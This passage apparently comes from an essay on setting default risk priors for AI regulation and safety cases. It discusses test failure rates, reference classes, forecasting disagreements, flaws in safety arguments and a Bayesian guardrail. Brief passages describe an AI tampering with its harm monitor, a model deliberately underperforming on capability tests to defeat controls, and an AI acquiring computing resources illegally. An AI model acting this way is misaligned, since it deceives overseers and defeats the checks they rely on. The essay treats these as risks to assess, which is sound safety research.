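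A verbal grade avoids false precision but still depends on a prior. Someone who calls a risk "very low" after a clean test has also judged how risky the model was beforehand and how well the test represents its use. Readers cannot see either judgement, and one may take "very low" to mean one in a hundred while another takes it to mean one in a million. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of a safety case sets a limit of 10⁻⁷ per year, so readers can at least see what has to be argued for.

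### A default that could be defended

For the tested rate, the uniform prior is the easiest default to defend, because its upper bound nearly matches the confidence bound and, unlike the Jeffreys prior, it does not depend on the plan for stopping the test. This matters in practice because AISI has released a tool that continues a test while the estimate is uncertain and stops once it is precise. The uniform prior gives a higher estimate than the Jeffreys prior after a test with no failures, but the difference matters little when the transfer to deployment could change the estimate a hundredfold.

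The developer and regulator would have to agree on what counts as a failure before testing begins. The prior should apply to the whole system, including its safeguards, since a uniform prior on each part would exaggerate the total. Each new model should start again from the default prior. A regulator might let an earlier model's record raise the estimate for its successor but not lower it. GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3 per cent could then have raised the estimate for Astra. This would be unfair to a developer who had fixed the problem, though new tests could show the fix fairly quickly if the old failure rate was several per cent.

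No comparable default exists for the factor between failure rates in testing and in use, because few published cases measure the same failure in both. Until there are more, a regulator could set a pessimistic range by rule, such as 1 to 1,000, and let developers replace it with evidence from a limited release. The release would need monitoring that reliably detects failures, users who resemble the later ones, and a model that does not change during it. It would also be defensible only if the people exposed could survive the first failure. This approach would not cover deliberate attacks, for which the regulator would need separate tests of how much effort an attack takes.

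## Default priors for AI catastrophes that have never happened

Assessors have no past cases from which to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill most of humanity. They also cannot use a limited release to correct a default prior, because that works only if people survive the first failure. People disagree about how AI would cause the harm, so assessors lack an agreed model in which only the failure rate is unknown. Their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction differ by factors of a hundred or more.

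### When the record fits rival theories

The 2026 essay *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* argues that evidence cannot settle the probability of an AI catastrophe that has never happened, even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. It calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks give about the same figure on the available evidence. The probability of an extinction-level asteroid impact is canonical, although nobody has seen one, because the frameworks use the same orbital mechanics and routine observations keep correcting the estimate.

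For AI, the essay contrasts two descriptions of the problem. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has compared building superhuman AI to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive today will eventually die if nothing changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects such AI to be catastrophic by default, replied with a parable in which AI is an approaching asteroid and Bostrom's reasoning is that of a cult. (These are only illustrations. Bostrom's paper does not defend a probability of catastrophe, and considers values from 1 to 99 per cent.)

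The essay treats each framework as a programming language. The complexity of a theory is the length of the shortest program that expresses it, and each extra bit halves the theory's prior weight. Theories that end in catastrophe are short in a language with built-in concepts for deceptive AI, while theories that end safely may be shorter in a language built around stable institutions. Both kinds of theory predict the rapid progress without catastrophe seen so far, so the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1 and Bayes' rule leaves the prior odds almost unchanged. The essay calls this evidential screening.

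Averaging over many theories does not help if the change of language favours a whole group of them. Suppose the high-risk theories give a 50 per cent probability of catastrophe and the low-risk theories 1 per cent. One language makes the high-risk theories ten bits shorter, which gives them 1,024 times the weight, and the other language does the same for the low-risk theories. The first assessor's estimate is

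(1024 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.01)/1025 = 0.4995,

and the second's is 0.0105. If the evidence can shift the odds by at most three bits, or a factor of eight, the first estimate will stay above 49 per cent and the second below 1.4 per cent.

A program can translate one language into the other, and its length limits how far the two priors can differ, so the essay does not conclude that any number is as good as another. But this limit is weak, because a translator of only 100 bits would let the weight of a single theory differ by a factor of 10³⁰.

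New evidence may also push the two camps in opposite directions. If an AI model discovers many unknown security flaws in software, one camp may conclude that AI is advancing faster than humans can control it, and the other that governments will now notice the danger and regulate it. The essay models the gap between the camps as a random walk. If the gap starts G steps wide, and a share q of observations widens it by one step while the rest narrow it by one, agreement takes G/(1 − 2q) observations on average if q is below one half. With a gap of 20 steps, that is 25 observations if one in ten widens the gap, and 1,000 if 49 in 100 do. If more than half widen it, the camps will probably never agree.

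A fully specified theory determines how probable an observation is, so two assessors who consider the same two theories must agree on the factor by which the observation changes the odds between the theories. They can disagree on that factor only for broad claims, such as "AI will cause a catastrophe", because these cover many specific theories, which the assessors may weight differently.

The screening argument, which claims that a thousand years of safe AI would not wash out the priors, covers fewer theories than the essay suggests. A theory that put the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent every year would give a thousand safe years a probability of only about 1 in 23,000. The theories that survive such a record are those in which the danger starts at a threshold AI has not yet reached. Many arguments about superhuman AI have this form.

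A reader objected in the comments that unprecedented events are often predictable. Aliens who had never seen a meteor strike could still use physics to work out what a Moon-sized meteor would do to their planet. The author agreed, but replied that those aliens would know the mechanism, whereas people dispute the mechanism for AI. The reader also argued that everyday facts about algorithms, economics and politics give an ideal reasoner more than enough evidence, and that such a reasoner could even simulate a million civilisations atom by atom. The author answered that more data are useless unless the rival theories predict them differently, and that computing power cannot replace the missing data.

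The essay's reply is correct if the theories fit the present equally well, which the essay assumes. Actual theories of AI risk make predictions about whether today's models deceive their testers or exceed their instructions, and those predictions can turn out to be wrong. How much they help distinguish the theories is an empirical question.

Less abstract estimates also depend on how the possibilities are described. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity could survive: AI progress stalls for technical reasons, society stops it, the systems turn out to have acceptable goals, or people detect and disable the dangerous ones. The probability of catastrophe is the product of the probabilities that each of these fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each is one half, the product is 1/16, or about 6 per cent. In a commentary on their paper, the philosopher Leonard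 Dung suggests a fifth way, that many powerful AI systems might keep one another in check. Including it with the same odds would cut the result to about 3 per cent. The usual method lists ways AI could destroy humanity, and underestimates the risk if it misses some. Dung suggests using the list of ways to survive for an upper bound and the usual method for a lower bound. But these are bounds only if the probabilities assigned to the listed possibilities are right, and those are mostly guesses.

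### A prior from reference classes

One can also ignore the mechanism and estimate the risk from similar events. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for human extinction caused by artificial general intelligence (AGI) that surpasses humans. He concluded that the prior probability of such an extinction by 2070 could be from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes. The table gives his weighted averages for a fifty-year period.

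| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Other alleged threats of human extinction | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Species lost after a more capable species arrives | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Incidents with current AI systems | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| All classes combined | 3.8% | 0.03% |

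(The geometric mean for current AI systems must contain an error, because it is higher than the largest estimate he gives for that class.)

His estimates differ partly because he counts different groups within a class. About 67 per cent of the genera of large animals died out soon after humans arrived. But other apes are intelligent too and have not caused extinctions, so he also divides this figure by the four living genera of great apes, which gives 17 per cent, and by the 72 genera of primates, which gives 0.9 per cent. The estimate is therefore 72 times higher if AGI resembles humans than if it resembles an average primate, and we cannot tell from the fossil record which it would resemble.

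For earlier inventions, he uses the Jeffreys prior. His highest figure, 6.3 per cent, comes from counting broad categories of invention and corresponds to about 7 trials without an extinction. His lowest, 0.6 per cent, comes from counting single inventions and corresponds to about 81. Using the uniform prior instead would nearly double both figures, a smaller effect than the tenfold difference between the two ways of counting.

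The method of averaging matters even more. If the estimate from one class is 10 per cent and the estimate from another is 0.001 per cent, their arithmetic mean is about 5 per cent and their geometric mean about 0.1 per cent. Across all his classes, the two means differ by a factor of more than 100. A single estimate of zero would make the geometric mean zero, so he replaced zeros with the next lowest value.

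Freitas-Groff calls the exercise rough and expects readers to adjust the results. He gave the most weight to the effects of capable species and the next most to other extinction threats. He defends the method partly because it shows which comparison someone has to rely on to reach a high or low figure, and it is useful for that. Hardly any of the reference classes supports a probability above one half. But the highest estimate is about 1,700 times the lowest, so the range is too wide to serve as a default until somebody chooses a point in it.

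### Whether policy can do without a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not use these probabilities. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory or a good forecasting record, and they find all three lacking for AI existential risk. They do not think animal extinctions or industrial accidents are evidence of whether people will build superhuman AI or lose control of it. They also argue that a government owes an explanation to the people whose freedom it restricts, such as developers who would have to stop publishing their models.

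In a forecasting tournament held in 2022, participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters, who have training in forecasting methods.

Track records cannot show which group is right. Suppose one forecaster knows and reports the true probability of every event, and another does the same but reports 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first forecaster is better under the logarithmic scoring rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score. A good record on elections and wars is therefore almost no evidence for preferring 1 per cent to one in a million.

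In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) replies that people who reject forecasts of AI catastrophe still make their own. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is "negligible", and they expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk. Both positions depend on a model of what AI will do. Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, thinks that expressing such beliefs as numbers makes them clearer and shows how they should change in response to events.

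Hickman's own example shows the benefit of using numbers, though not in the way she intended. One person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of a hugely disruptive AI-enabled cyberattack at 1 per cent. Hickman supposes that after such an attack, this person might raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand. But an observation with a probability of 1 per cent can multiply the probability of anything else by at most 100, so the risk could not exceed one in 10,000. Nobody could have caught this mistake if the person had only called the risk "negligible" and then "worrying".

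A decision not to act also implies something about the probability. Suppose a regulation would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people, and a government values each life at $1 million. The regulation is worth its cost if the probability of the catastrophe exceeds

10¹⁰/(0.5 × 8 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶.

A government that rejects the regulation because of its cost is acting as if the probability were below this threshold, or as if the regulation would not work. It does not need a precise estimate, but it has to judge whether the risk is above or below the threshold. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* similarly sets a threshold, arguing that even a 1 per cent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify precautions.

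Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that assigning a burden of proof does not commit them to a belief about how likely a catastrophe is. They place the burden on those who want to restrict freedom, and would let development continue until someone justifies a high estimate of the risk. A safety case starts from the opposite presumption, that developers must show their system is safe before they proceed. When the evidence is too weak to overturn either regulatory default, the choice between them decides the policy.

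### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

A developer who bears the burden of proof will usually offer an argument that catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that the resulting probability holds only if the argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

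Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10⁻⁹. Its argument looks solid, with only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the risk if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound contributes just under 10⁻⁹ to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes 10⁻⁶. The total is therefore about a thousand times the reported risk, and almost all of it comes from the case the report did not analyse.

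The true flaw rate may be higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals' papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible errors into errors of theory, model and calculation. In 1954, for example, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons and got fifteen because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

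Safety arguments have failed too. Before a particle collider started running at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists argued that it would not destroy the Earth, since cosmic rays had caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying it. One analysis of about 30 steps put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3 per cent. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because observers live only on planets that have escaped such disasters, even if the disasters are common. Their corrected upper bound was even lower, at 10⁻¹² per year. The same flaw would affect an argument that AI is safe because humanity has survived it so far.

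When the reported risk is 10⁻⁹, almost any other value is higher, so correcting a flaw could raise the estimate far more than it could lower it. The formula also applies to the paper itself. Even if there were a 90 per cent chance that the paper is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the combined estimate would be about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the reported risk.

If a flawed argument in a safety case gives no information about the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe, then P(X | not A) in the formula is the default prior, the probability we would have assigned without the argument. With a flaw rate of 1 in 1,000, the ends of Freitas-Groff's range would give total risks of 10⁻⁷ and about 1 in 6,000 for the period to 2070, however small the risk estimated in the argument.

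### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a bound that holds even though nobody knows which theory is true. They propose a guardrail that checks each action an AI system is about to take. It updates the probabilities of a list of theories about the world by Bayes' rule, and blocks the action if it would be too dangerous under a cautious but still plausible theory.

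When observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the true theory eventually has a higher posterior probability than any other. If the guardrail picks the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm, then after enough data the true probability of harm is no higher than that theory predicts. But the result does not establish how much data is enough, and an AI system that acts on the world changes the data it receives.

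A second result does not require independence. On average, the inverse of the true theory's posterior probability does not rise as data arrive, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior never falls below δ times the theory's prior. For example, if the true theory has a prior of 1 per cent and δ is 5 per cent, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that its posterior never falls below 0.05 per cent. The guardrail can therefore discard theories well below that level and act on the most pessimistic of the rest.

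Suppose there are only two theories about an action. One has a prior of 1 per cent and implies a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the other implies that the action is safe. Both fit the record equally well, so the record does not change their odds. The average risk, weighted by the probability of each theory, is 0.5 per cent, but the cautious bound is 50 per cent. Removing the dangerous theory from the list would require evidence about 20 times as probable under the safe theory as under the dangerous one, and screening makes such evidence hard to find.

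The guarantee also requires the true theory to be on the list with a prior above zero, and the assessor has to assume a value for that prior. If it were one in a million instead of 1 per cent, the guardrail would have to keep theories with 10,000 times less support. If nobody has thought of the mechanism that causes the catastrophe, the list may not include it, and the guarantee would not apply.

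Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten options, and any reward above a certain level ends the game in an explosion. The guardrail's candidate theories always included the true one. When it kept very unlikely theories, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When it kept only the leading theories, it rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. At intermediate settings, it did about as well as a simple average over the theories. The researchers list excessive caution and the difficulty of computing the posterior for realistic theories among the open problems.

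They also discuss two theories, "harm has occurred" and "the monitor has recorded harm", which agree as long as the monitor works. No data from a working monitor can separate them, so a system meant to avoid harm could instead avoid only recorded harm, by tampering with the monitor. This is an example of evidential screening, and the cautious response is to keep both theories under consideration.

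### How the usual sources of a default fare

Formal rules such as the Jeffreys prior need a model, usually one with repeated trials, and AI catastrophes have no set definition of a trial. If each year counts as a trial, the Jeffreys prior gives an annual risk of 0.7 per cent after the seventy years without a catastrophe since AI research began in 1956. Counting only the four years or so since the release of ChatGPT gives 10 per cent. Weighting theories by their simplicity does not require trials, but the weights depend on the language used to express the theories. With either method, the estimate depends on how the analyst chooses to describe the problem.

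Track records are slightly more useful. Powerful newcomers and new products have done serious harm often enough that a default as low as 10⁻⁹ for all future AI is hard to defend. Track records cannot narrow the range much further, because it is wide due to disagreement about which cases are similar to AI, and more data on rockets or mammoth extinctions would not resolve that.

Worst-case reasoning again needs some starting assumption about the risk, since otherwise the worst case is certain catastrophe. That assumption might be "90 per cent confidence that the annual risk is below 10⁻⁴", but there is no record to support it. It is also unclear which choice is cautious if refusing AI carries large risks of its own, as Bostrom's surgery comparison suggests.

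A regulatory convention is the least vulnerable to these objections, because it does not have to be true. But after an extinction, nobody would be left to compare the results of a lenient rule with those of a strict one. A legislature can still choose a default and say openly that it is a choice.

### What a rebuttable default would have to specify

The rule would first have to define the event in a way that someone can check. A common definition of existential catastrophe, "permanent loss of humanity's potential", can't be checked because no finite stretch of history can confirm that humanity will never recover. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* proves that any program for sorting simulated futures by this definition must get some of them wrong. The event in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, at least 1,000 deaths within a year, is far easier to verify, but it leaves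 some outcomes out. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that analysts are at least as concerned about outcomes that would be as bad as extinction without involving it. The difference can be large. Freitas-Groff's classes, for example, gave 5 to 60 per cent for the share of present human resources that AGI would control.

The rule must also specify whose risk it measures and over what period. If fifty models a year each carried a risk of 10⁻⁷, their combined risk would be 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year. It must also specify which safeguards the default assumes, because a developer could otherwise claim credit for safeguards already included. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay observed that AI, unlike an asteroid's path, has no natural baseline without human action, because making a system controllable is part of making it a good product.

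The parties must then agree on what would change the estimate. The 2026 essay proposes looking for precursors, which are observable events that rival camps accept as necessary steps towards a catastrophe, such as an AI system illegally acquiring $100 million of computing resources without human help. Before anyone looks, the camps must also agree on which way the observation should move the estimate. Suppose such an event has a 20 per cent chance each year under a theory that AI is dangerous and a 1 per cent chance under a theory that it is safe, and the default gives the first theory a weight of 1 per cent. One precursor would raise that weight to 17 per cent, while ten years without one would lower it to 0.12 per cent.

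If a catastrophe can't happen without the precursor, the precursor's probability is an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. But ten years without a precursor support a 95 per cent confidence upper bound of only 26 per cent on its annual probability. Seeing a precursor can therefore raise a default quickly, but years without one lower it slowly and never to anything like 10⁻⁷. Precursor records also leave the step from precursor to catastrophe untested. Freitas-Groff tried to estimate such a step by extrapolating from recorded AI incidents to one that kills eight billion people, and called the fit poor.

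To lower the estimated risk far below the default, a developer needs an argument about the design, and the chance that the argument is flawed limits how much it can lower the estimate. If the risk returns to the default whenever the argument fails, the total risk cannot be lower than the default multiplied by the chance of a flaw. Flaws, unlike the catastrophe itself, can be counted, and a regulator could do this by having independent teams re-examine old safety cases. If they found serious errors in 3 out of 100, a uniform prior would put the flaw rate at 4/102, or about 4 per cent, and a single argument that looked sound could lower the default by a factor of 26 at most. Any errors the teams missed would make the maximum reduction smaller.

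A second argument with the same flaw rate could lower the estimated risk by another factor of 26 if the two arguments' errors were independent. Ord and colleagues praise a later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider for using three arguments, each covering the case where the previous ones fail. For AI, the first argument might be that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and the second that outside controls would contain the model if it had that ability. Both would fail if the model had deliberately underperformed in its tests and the developer had based the controls on those results.
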